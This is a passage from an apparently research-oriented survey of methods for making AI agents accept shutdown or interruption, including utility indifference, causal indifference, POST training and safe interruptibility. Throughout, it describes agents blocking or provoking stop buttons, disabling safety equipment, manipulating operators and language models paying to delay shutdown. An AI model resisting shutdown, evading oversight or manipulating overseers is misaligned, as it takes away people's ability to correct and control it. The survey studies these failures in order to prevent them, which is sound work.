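They also suggest that a robot can detect a bad model by obeying every order for a trial period and then checking how well its model would have predicted those orders. If the predictions were good, the robot starts using its own judgment. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. Carey shows how this can fail. Suppose the robot cannot tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one when it acts by itself, while the human always orders the better one. Because both look like the same action to the robot, it concludes that its model predicted every order correctly, and it performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later shutdown command.

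### When neither side knows everything

Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows, while keeping a rational human and a payoff that both sides share. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files, which is equally likely to be legacy code or modern code. The human's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only the type of code, and the human knows only the version. Running the code has these values:

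| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. But an assistant with legacy code could infer from a refusal that the version is 1.0, on which legacy code works, so the stop would be evidence in favour of going ahead. The two do best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. A human who knows this plan can also infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

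The human in this example makes no mistakes given what they know. The stop misleads because the human bases it on an average over two types of code, while the assistant knows which type it has. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is an optimal plan if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human does not, and that never asking is an optimal plan if the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant does not. The second result is worrying for highly capable systems, which may come to know far more than the people supervising them.

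The assistant could tell the human what it knows. This works if it can report everything, but Garber and colleagues argue that a limited channel can make it wait for the human less often. In their example, the assistant makes one of three observations, two of which can be arbitrarily rare. If it cannot send messages, it does best by always waiting, for an average payoff of 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, it can wait in the two rare cases, report which one has occurred, and act alone in the common case, for a payoff of 9.75. With three messages, it can go back to always waiting.

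The proof overlooks a plan that also yields 9.75 with two messages. In that plan, the assistant always waits and uses the same message for the common case and one of the rare ones. The printed example therefore shows only that acting alone can be as good as waiting. The result still holds, because raising one of the payoffs by half breaks the tie in favour of acting alone without changing the best plan when there are no messages.

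Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can be a problem even when an assistant does so only to serve the payoff it shares with the human, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. A person might, for example, want to be asked before any program deletes their files, even if asking makes the average result slightly worse.

### When the robot does not trust the signal

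Neth raises two further objections. The first is that a robot may not value learning. Good's theorem on free information applies to agents that maximize expected value and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. Designers could have good reasons to build a different kind of robot, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when it lacks the information for exact ones. Both kinds sometimes prefer to avoid free information. The first kind, for instance, gives extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic robot should allow for the possibility that it will update badly. Neth points out that if there is any chance of this, however small, there is some situation in which the robot should refuse information.

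This shows that Good's theorem does not guarantee deference in real systems, but not how often they would refuse to learn. In Benavoli and colleagues' simple simulations, robots with only rough estimates of their own uncertainty still deferred. Neth responds to this kind of point by arguing that a single failure could be catastrophic and that nobody has given a good reason to expect failures to be very rare.

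The second objection is that a value-learning robot may doubt that it will learn what people actually want. It might mishear them, or they might lie, deceive themselves or have strategic reasons to mislead it. Neth returns to Rob, the assistant that is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. If her answer is always correct, asking raises Rob's expected payoff only from 40 to 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is more than about 1.2%. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would want to book even after hearing her say no.

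The 1.2% figure depends on Alice being as likely to make a big mistake as a small one. If she is noisily rational and makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, Rob should ask as long as her overall error rate is below about 8%. But a bad microphone can turn "no" into "yes" no matter how much is at stake. Neth can also construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident at the start.

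Neth's more serious point is that this confidence comes from the robot's prior over human preferences. Once signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on that prior. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want, but a good prior may be just as hard to write down. In Neth's example, a robot is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it also has some doubt about whether it would understand our answer, it may go ahead without asking.

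Thorstad would expect most agents to listen in a case like this, because a request to shut down is a credible warning. It should make the agent think rare catastrophes are more likely, especially if people can say how worried they are. The arithmetic supports this when the agent understands what is at stake. Suppose a bad trip by the warehouse robot would burn the warehouse down, a loss of 20,000 instead of 20. With the same fallible owner, the robot should heed a stop unless it thinks the chance of a bad trip is below about 1 in 18,000. Ignoring the stop would require extreme confidence, so Thorstad's argument is a good reply to cases that depend on small human errors or moderate confidence.

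A warning does not help with Carey's faulty robot, which values the disaster at +54 and so has no reason to avoid it. A warning is also less convincing when the person giving it lacks information that the robot has, as in the file-deletion example. Thorstad responds that critics need to argue for the assumption that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts a catastrophe, but it is less persuasive as a reason to rely on informative stops. As Carey points out, a shutdown button is for occasions when every other safeguard has failed, so it has to be able to stop even a badly confused agent.

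## Agents made indifferent to being stopped

With utility indifference, a stop does not have to be informative. The designer adjusts a robot's rewards so that the robot expects the same value whether or not it is stopped, and so gains nothing by preventing a stop. The robot does not have to think the stop was right or know anything about what its owner wants.

The robot in these designs knows its reward function, R, and plans ahead to earn as much reward as it can. A stop command switches it to a second function, R′, which scores how well it shuts down, for instance whether it parks clear of the doors. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of alignment research, explains why the switch has to be part of the robot's goal. If engineers instead added a shutdown routine to a robot that aims only at R, and the robot could edit its own code, it would have a reason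 to delete the routine, because the routine would reduce its reward.

### Paying the robot for what it loses

Suppose a warehouse robot plans its day in the morning. If it just works, it delivers 5 boxes before noon, and there is a 40% chance that the owner stops it then. It could instead spend part of the morning blocking the stop button, or provoking the owner into pressing it. Either would cut its morning deliveries to 3 boxes. An afternoon of work is worth 10 under R, and parking after a stop is worth whatever the designer has written into R′.

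If parking is worth 1, working normally has an expected value of 5 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 11.4, and blocking the button is worth 3 + 10 = 13, so the robot blocks the button. If the designer raises the reward for parking to 30, the robot does best by getting itself stopped. The designer would have to make the reward for parking exactly equal to what the robot could earn on a given afternoon, without knowing that amount in advance.

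Adding a constant to a reward function does not change which actions score best under it. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind safe interruptibility, therefore proposed adding whatever amount makes being stopped worth as much as continuing to work, and having the robot calculate that amount. In this example, an afternoon's work is worth 10, so the amount added for a stop at noon is 9 if parking is worth 1, and −20 if parking is worth 30.

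| Morning plan | No compensation, parking worth 1 | No compensation, parking worth 30 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 11.4 | 23 | 15 |
| Block the button | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Provoke a stop | 4 | 33 | 13 |

With compensation, leaving the button alone would be worth 15 even if the chance of a stop were 90%.

Soares and colleagues gave the idea a more exact form in 2015. Their agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. If nobody presses it, the agent gets R. If somebody does, the agent gets R′ plus a compensation f, where

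f = E[R | no press] − E[R′ | press].

Both averages depend on the agent's first action. If p is the probability of a press, that action is worth

(1 − p)E[R | no press] + p(E[R′ | press] + f) = E[R | no press],

and p has dropped out. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe the result as an agent that chooses its first action as if no shutdown instruction could occur.

This version is flawed because the agent cares only about how things go when nobody presses the button, so it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when there is bad news. Arbital illustrates the problem with a related design that gives the two reward functions fixed weights. In its example, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, and the AI takes control of its own button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid misses in every future where the button isn't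 pressed, so the AI calculates that the outlook is much better, even though it has done nothing about the asteroid.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate the compensation at the moment of the switch, from everything that has happened up to then. They call it a corrective reward:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most reward the agent could expect from that point if it continued with R, and V(R′) is the reward it expects under R′. C and the later rewards under R′ add up to V*(R), so switching is worth the same to the agent as continuing. The agent no longer gains from the asteroid trick, because V*(R) is also low after a strike. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent makes the best choices for R before the switch and the best choices for R′ afterwards. The agent cannot change C once it has received it, so it can then gain only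 by doing well under R′.

The method works for any change of goal. In one example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Human staff check the ID of one person in a hundred. If the robot adds up its rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because this gives an average reward of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for judging ages honestly. A corrective reward between the two jobs cancels what the robot would gain later from the extra wristbands. The robot then judges ages as well as it can, and later serves anyone with a wristband.

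### Acting as if no stop could come

A related method makes the agent behave as if some event could never happen, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief. They compare two gamblers. One is certain that a coin will land tails. The other has no such belief, but will end up with the same fixed sum if the coin lands heads, regardless of any bets placed. Both will bet on tails at any odds, because the second gambler's bets matter only if the coin lands tails.

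The same holds for a robot and a stop. Suppose the robot gets R if no stop comes and a constant c if one does. A plan is then worth

P(stop) × c + (1 − P(stop)) × E[R | no stop].

If the robot cannot affect P(stop), the first product and the factor (1 − P(stop)) are the same for every plan. Plans then differ in value only through E[R | no stop], which is what a robot would maximize if it were certain that no stop would come.

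For example, suppose safety inspectors visit the warehouse on 40% of afternoons, and the owner has to stop the robot when they do. The robot can move one large load, for a reward of 10 if it finishes and 0 if it is stopped, or do small jobs for a reward of 7 either way. An ordinary robot chooses the small jobs, because the large load is worth only 6 on average. If the robot instead gets a reward of 3 whenever it is stopped, whatever it was doing, the large load is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.2 and the small jobs are worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4. The robot then chooses the large load, as it would if it were never stopped. Replacing the 3 with another constant would change both totals by the same amount, so the robot would make the same choice.

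The robot's beliefs about inspectors remain accurate, and it could still tell the owner that a visit is likely. But the equivalence holds only if the stop is unriggable, meaning the robot cannot change the probability of being stopped. If the robot could keep the inspectors out by giving up 1 of its reward, it would do so, because a sure 9 is better than an expected 7.2. If the constant were 30, it would invite them in. A corrective reward does not have this weakness, because it matches what the robot would have earned.

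### What a stop cannot change

In the off-switch game, a stop could change the robot's belief about the value of its action. An indifferent robot has no such belief, because its reward function R assigns every outcome a definite score. The robot may learn facts from a stop, such as that its owner is in the building, but no fact about the owner changes the score for a delivered box.

The corrective reward also values the lost work according to R. If the owner presses stop because the robot is breaking the goods, the robot's compensation still includes the full 10 for an afternoon of delivering broken goods. If the owner restarts it with R unchanged, it will value that work as it did before.

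People can still use indifference to correct the robot by hand. Instead of a shutdown function, R′ could be a better version of R, for instance one that counts only unbroken goods, and the robot would accept the change without having tried to prevent it. But somebody has to notice the breakages, work out what R got wrong and write R′, since the press only selects a function that already exists. Arbital treats this as a very simple case of value learning, because the agent's goal depends on something it observes. It is difficult to extend that dependence to complicated observations without giving the agent a reason to tamper with them.

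### Brakes, helpers and uninformed owners

Suppose the warehouse robot has an emergency brake that it uses only when parking after a stop. Without the brake it could carry one more box in the morning, but a stop would end in a crash, which R′ scores at −50. The corrective reward would then rise from 9 to 60, so a stop would still be worth 10 in total. The robot removes the brake because removing it is worth 16, compared with 15 for keeping it.

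Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with the objection that, under Armstrong's original proposal, an agent that can modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function. The compensation contains R′ with a minus sign, so it cancels out any damage the agent does to its prospects under R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke note a similar weakness in the corrective reward, which an agent could delete without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest changing it to V*(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′), with a small ε, so that the agent keeps a slight interest in R′. With ε at 0.1, the robot would lose 0.4 × 0.1 × 51, or about 2, by removing the brake, so it would keep it. With ε at 0.01, the robot would still remove the brake. A larger ε also gives the robot more of a stake in whether it is stopped, which the compensation was supposed to eliminate.

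Helpers raise the same problem. If the robot builds a second robot to carry boxes, and adding a stop button to the helper takes a little time or money, a planner that gives no weight to stops will leave the button out. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) notes that Soares and colleagues proved that their own designs fail the requirement that new agents also obey the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem remained wide open.

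The robot's incentives depend on how the designer calculates the compensation. Carey examines a naive version that gives the robot the reward it would expect once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. The robot is then indifferent to the press, but it still has an incentive to take a route that never passes the button if that route offers more reward.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, repairs some of this. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes

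E[R | do(no press)] + E[R′ | do(press)].

The term "do" means the agent imagines someone setting the button by hand, whatever else is going on. It therefore plans for both cases and ignores how its actions might affect which one occurs. In the brake example, keeping the brake scores 15 + 1 = 16 and removing it scores 16 − 50 = −34, so the robot keeps the brake. It also has a reason to give its helper a stop button. The asteroid trick fails because a press that someone sets by hand has no connection with the asteroid.

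This indifference prevents the agent from treating a press of the stop button as evidence, even about its surroundings. Even if the owner usually presses stop on seeing smoke, the robot's plan for being stopped does not allow for a fire. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it assigns a very low probability to the world it is in.

Carey and Everitt compare the two methods as follows.

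| Does the agent have a reason to ... | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| prevent or provoke a press? | No | No |
| maintain equipment used only in a shutdown? | No | Yes |
| avoid building helpers that nobody can stop? | No | Yes |
| make sure the human is well informed? | No | No |

The last row matters because a stop button protects people only if they know when to press it. Carey and Everitt call a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. They prove that an agent does people no harm on average if it always obeys shutdown requests, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not itself do harm. The caution condition excludes agents that make themselves indispensable to avoid being stopped.

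Neither kind of indifference guarantees the operator's vigilance. In one example, an AI system can gain a little extra reward by manipulating its operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown when they want one. Under either method, the system obeys every request it receives but still manipulates the operator. It does this for the extra reward, not to avoid shutdown, and it has no reason to give up that reward to protect the operator's judgment. The operator's average payoff is −1/4, which is no better than shutting the system down.

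Carey and Everitt propose instead to make obedience, vigilance and caution fixed constraints on what the agent may do. This works in theory, but they point out that the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to what the human really wants. A designer who could write that down could build an agent to pursue it directly and would have much less need for a stop button. Ensuring vigilance therefore brings back at least part of the problem that indifference was meant to avoid. They suggest that partial substitutes may be enough, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or using interpretability tools to detect lying.

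### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a different way to make an agent accept shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until it shuts down. Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one. An agent counts as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

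Lacking a preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. Suppose an agent valued a short run with 2 coins as much as a long run with 4 coins, and as much as a long run with 5. It would then have to value the two long runs equally, and would have no reason to collect the fifth coin. A POST agent always takes 5 coins over 4 in a long run, but chooses at random between either long run and the short one.

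Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies that an agent will not give anything up to change how long it is likely to run. Resisting shutdown usually requires giving something up, such as the time spent blocking a button, so such an agent should leave the button alone.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. Each maze shuts the agent down after a set number of steps and contains a button that delays the shutdown. The agent plays the same maze 32 times in a row, and the reward for a coin of value c is

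λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of run lengths available, and n is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length. The most it could collect in a run of that length is m, and λ is a constant below 1, set at 0.9 for the mazes. The exponent measures how far the agent has overused a length. If it has chosen the long run in 8 of its first 10 attempts, another long run earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, times the normal reward, while a short run earns about 1.37 times the normal reward. Over many runs, the agent does best by choosing each length equally often and collecting all it can in each run.

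The researchers scored agents on neutrality, which measures how evenly they mix the lengths, and on usefulness, the share of the available coins they collect given the length they chose. In mazes the agents had not seen, the new reward raised neutrality from 0 to about 0.75 under one training algorithm and 0.77 under another. Usefulness also rose, from 0.67 under the first algorithm and 0.64 under the second to 0.74 under both. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that acting at random kept the agents from fitting the training mazes too closely. Thornley and colleagues had earlier found similar behaviour in simpler agents, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025).

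A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tests whether they will accept a lower score to make an early shutdown less likely. In one test question, a model is drafting a speech. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft that scores 9. It can put effort into cutting the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but either draft would then score one point less. The average score would rise from 6 to 6.5, so a model that cared only about its average would make the effort. A POST agent should refuse, because its draft would score lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

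Before training, the average probability of paying was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training cut Qwen's to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. This is good evidence that the training carries over to a kind of choice it did not include, though the models were answering multiple-choice questions, not facing shutdown. The training's effect on Llama was also too broad, making it less likely to change its shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

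Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much, and compares a POST agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent does the best it can with each run length but ignores that it could choose a longer run and collect more.

If the short run offers 2 coins and the long run offers 4, a neutral agent collects 3 on average instead of the possible 4. If the long run offers 400, the agent collects 201 on average and still gets a perfect score for usefulness. The number of coins it gives up has no upper limit, though with two lengths it always collects, on average, at least half of what the better one offers. With ten lengths, only one of which offers any coins, it would give up 90% of them on average.

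Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds that the expected number of coins would be a closer match, but that an agent would have to choose the longer run every time to score well on it. That agent would have a preference about when it shuts down, which the training is meant to prevent. Thornley expects a smaller loss of usefulness in practice, because a neutral agent should act like one that is certain it cannot affect how long it will run, and such an agent can still work well in whatever time it has. The researchers plan to test this but have not yet done so.

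Thorstad is right about the behaviour that the training rewards. How much it matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If the warehouse owner can extend the robot's shift, the robot does not need to try to get a longer one, and the loss may be small. If the robot has to recharge itself to finish a job, it could be much less useful if it won't give anything up to run longer.

POST does not help an agent learn from being stopped, because the agent treats a stop only as the end of a run. A robot that has learned to value broken goods will deliver as many as it can in the time it has, and will do the same after a restart.

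### Obedience without a model of human values

Indifference can work even when a robot is badly wrong about what people want. Carey's faulty robot, which valued a disaster at +54 because of a sign error, ignored a shutdown command. With a corrective reward, it would value being stopped at the same 54, so it would have no reason to resist. The reward is based on the robot's own mistaken values, so the designer does not have to find the mistake first. Armstrong and O'Rourke present this as a main attraction of their methods, which can make an agent safer even if its reward function is too complex for people to understand. They also expect the indifference to persist in an agent much more capable than its controllers.

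The off-switch game offers no such protection. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the game's result depends on an agent already trying to maximize what a human wants, and building one is a hard unsolved problem. The paper proposes another method that, like indifference, can start from any goal. An indifferent agent also does not need a model of the human to decide whether to obey, so it avoids errors from misjudging how often people press stop by mistake.

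The designer still has to get the corrective reward right, because a sign error in it could give the robot a strong motive to seek or avoid a stop. R′ also has to describe a safe shutdown, which Carey and Everitt note is hard for a system that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other agents. Indifference does nothing to prevent harm before someone presses the button. Carey's faulty robot would still choose the disastrous action and would have no reason to warn anyone.

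POST is likewise meant as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals. Thornley argues that it should be easier to train reliably than good values, because trainers can easily see how long a run lasted but may misjudge whether its outcome was what people wanted. If POST is just as hard to train, it will be a poor safeguard, since it could fail in the same agents whose values have gone wrong. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and other conditions hold up in unfamiliar situations.

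## Learning agents that leave interruptions out of what they learn

Indifference methods suit robots that plan ahead, but Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learns by trial and error. It ends up staying indoors because the owner's stops for rain pull the average reward for outdoor work below the reward for sorting boxes. The robot can learn this without any information about the stop button, just by averaging the rewards that followed each choice. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the robot treating the stops as part of its task, while the owner considers them external to it.

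A simple remedy would be to delete the interrupted trips from the robot's records. This works for rain, because the remaining trips are all dry and have a reward of 1. It fails if people tend to stop the agent when things go badly. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, describes an agent with two actions, worth 1/2 and 1/3 on average (leaving out a discount that applies to both). The second action sometimes leads to a bad state. If someone interrupts the agent whenever it gets there and deletes those episodes, only the good outcomes remain, and the second action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then chooses that action, and people have to interrupt it more often.

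### Making the interruption the robot's own behaviour

Orseau and Armstrong leave the records alone and change what an interruption is. When someone interrupts the agent, a different policy temporarily takes over its choice of actions, so that in the records the agent seems to have decided to behave differently. The policy it actually follows is

INT(π) = θI·π_INT + (1 − θI)·π

- π is the base policy, which the agent learns and would follow if left alone.
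- π_INT is the interruption policy, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff.
- I is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption. In the simplest case it is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 if not.
- θ is the probability that the agent obeys when I is 1.

The agent therefore follows π_INT with probability θI and π otherwise. Both θ and I are part of the agent and don't describe how likely a person is to press the button, so the design needs no model of the person.

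This formula can make any policy interruptible, in roughly the sense used in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Safe interruptibility further requires that the agent learn a base policy that eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions, whatever the interruption rule and interruption policy. In each situation the interrupted agent actually reaches, the comparison is between the rewards the two policies would earn from then on if nobody interrupted the agent again. The gap between these rewards must shrink to zero over time. A weaker version requires only the average gap to do so.

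The definition lets θ start below 1, as long as it approaches 1, because an agent that always obeyed might never learn what lies beyond the point where people stop it. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong's proofs allow is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t counts the agent's steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would ignore about 14% of stops at step 1,000 and about 7% at step 1,000,000, which is a drawback for an emergency button. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) use similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that the slow pace covers the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice.

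### An agent that avoids the place where people stop it

An agent can fail this condition by being good at earning reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount γ of 0.5. The agent starts in state 1, where action *a* earns 1 and moves it to state 2, and action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps it there in state 1. In state 2, *a* earns 1 and *b* earns 0. Interruptions can happen only in state 2, and they force the agent to take *b*.

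Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*, which is worth

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Now suppose an interruption occurs in state 2 with a probability of at least 0.5. Even if it could happen only on the agent's first visit, the same policy would be worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75.

Taking *b* in state 1 forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8, so an agent that counts interruptions prefers *b*. It never enters state 2 again, so nobody interrupts it again. Its policy is the best one with interruptions, but without them it is worth 0.2 less than the best policy, and more experience will not reduce that difference.

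### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning by trial and error. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, gets reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then updates its estimate to

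(1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa updates its estimate to

(1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Each rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards the value in square brackets.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent has learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. In state 2, *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 1. The agent takes *a* in state 1, earns 1, and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces it to take *b*.

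| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Value towards which the estimate for *a* in state 1 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | *a*, the best available | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | *b*, the forced action | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | *a*, the choice of its own policy | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

Interruptions leave Q-learning's estimate unchanged but lower Sarsa's, and after enough of them the Sarsa agent switches to *b*. The only change in Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's fix, is that the agent updates its table using an a′ drawn from its own base policy instead of the action that the interruption imposed. Like any learner, it also tries a random action now and then. Armstrong and O'Rourke place this work alongside their corrective rewards, as a case where the policy changes but the reward function does not.

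Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their proofs assume a finite number of states, a way to get from any state to any other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. They call these assumptions strong. They also prove the weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible as easily. Developers now commonly use methods of this kind to train language models.

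Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about the best policy while following another, and Sarsa is "on-policy". Whether they ignore interruptions depends on which next action goes into the update, not on this distinction. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that the repaired Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is still on-policy but ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. They also extend the Q-learning result from interruptions to any mechanism that replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, do take such replacements into account, because a replaced action changes the total.

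### Tests in small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two more powerful learning algorithms in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. Its direct path runs through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being held in place until the episode ends. It can also take a longer path over a button that disables these interruptions. The on-policy algorithm, A2C, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

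Rainbow passed only after Leike and colleagues made a small change to their code so that it recorded the action the agent took, not the one it intended. The interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move upwards, which kept it in the same place. If the code had recorded the intended move, the agent would have learned that going left sometimes leaves it stuck.

The same condition applies in the original warehouse. If the owner switches the robot off and carries it inside, neither step is the robot's own action. A Q-learning robot would record that it went out for a box and got nothing, and it would learn to stay indoors. The theorem applies only if the stop makes the robot drive itself inside and the robot records that it did so. The robot then learns, correctly and harmlessly, that driving in without a box earns nothing.

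Ignoring overrides can also be a fault. In another of Leike and colleagues' worlds, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. An algorithm like Q-learning drinks it, because it values each position as if the agent could still follow its best plan from there. Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on versions of both worlds. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. An algorithm can handle both worlds correctly only if the designer decides in advance which disturbances to treat as overrides and which as events in the world.

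Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the warehouse test without telling them the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. But its written reasoning mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, and the interruption itself for picking that object up. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence of safe interruptibility, which is a property of how an agent learns over many episodes.

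### Several agents, simulated worlds and memory

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam sometimes takes the controls to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car learns that tailgating prevents the slowdowns, and that this benefit outweighs the small penalty for it. Adam can still brake, but he is afraid to, even on snow. This can happen even if each car uses an algorithm that is safely interruptible by itself, because Bob's car treats Adam's braking as part of the traffic.

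El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that interruptions not affect how any agent updates its estimates, given the current situation and the action taken. Agents that observe everyone's actions and learn the value of each combination can meet this condition with Q-learning, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Agents that track only their own actions cannot meet it without a signal that someone has interrupted an agent, which lets them discard that step. Unlike deleting whole episodes, discarding single steps is safe here because the chance of an interruption in this model does not depend on how the step turns out.

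Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, hide the interruption from the agent completely. Their button switches the agent's sensors and motors to a simulated world, where it keeps working and collecting rewards while the operator steers the real robot. After the operator releases control, a copy of the agent that cannot learn drives the robot back to its post before the original returns to the real world. In their grid world, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to disable the button, probably because it did not record the operator's remote control as its own actions. With the simulation, the agent left the button alone and by its own count earned the maximum of 9,967 points, although the real robot spent 263 of 1,000 steps away from its post or returning to it.

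Without the gradual return, a small change to the layout and rewards made the agent disable the button every time. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that their full method always works and no guarantee for an agent that can inspect its own code. The method also requires a simulation indistinguishable from reality. Because the events their robot records during a stop never happened, it learns less from the stop than a Q-learning robot does in Orseau and Armstrong's design.

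An agent that leaves interruptions out of what it learns can still be unsafe when it regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose navigation policy has a memory of recent observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating, but the observations result from someone else's manoeuvres. This made the drones more likely to collide after they regained control. Conrad and colleagues built three versions that give the memory information about the interruption, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74% without doing worse on uninterrupted flights. Information about an override can therefore help an agent, even if the override should not change how it values its actions.

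### Agents that expect to be stopped

Yudkowsky points out that Orseau and Armstrong's method changes only what happens after an actual interruption. It does not cover an AI that has never been switched off but foresees that it will be. An advanced AI would also have no reason to keep the code that makes it interruptible if it knew about that code.

Orseau and Armstrong offer their idealised agent as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. The agent plans far ahead, but its foresight is harmless in this setting because it always plans as if it will carry out its own choices, with no override. *Corrigibility Transformation* states more generally that the method needs a description of the world that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. A language model that has read about off switches can hardly meet that condition.

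An agent also should not act as if no interruption will come when one is certain. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that someone interrupts for an hour every night at 2 a.m. People would want the agent to put its work in order first, which Orseau and Armstrong say may require a completely different solution.

### If the reward function is wrong

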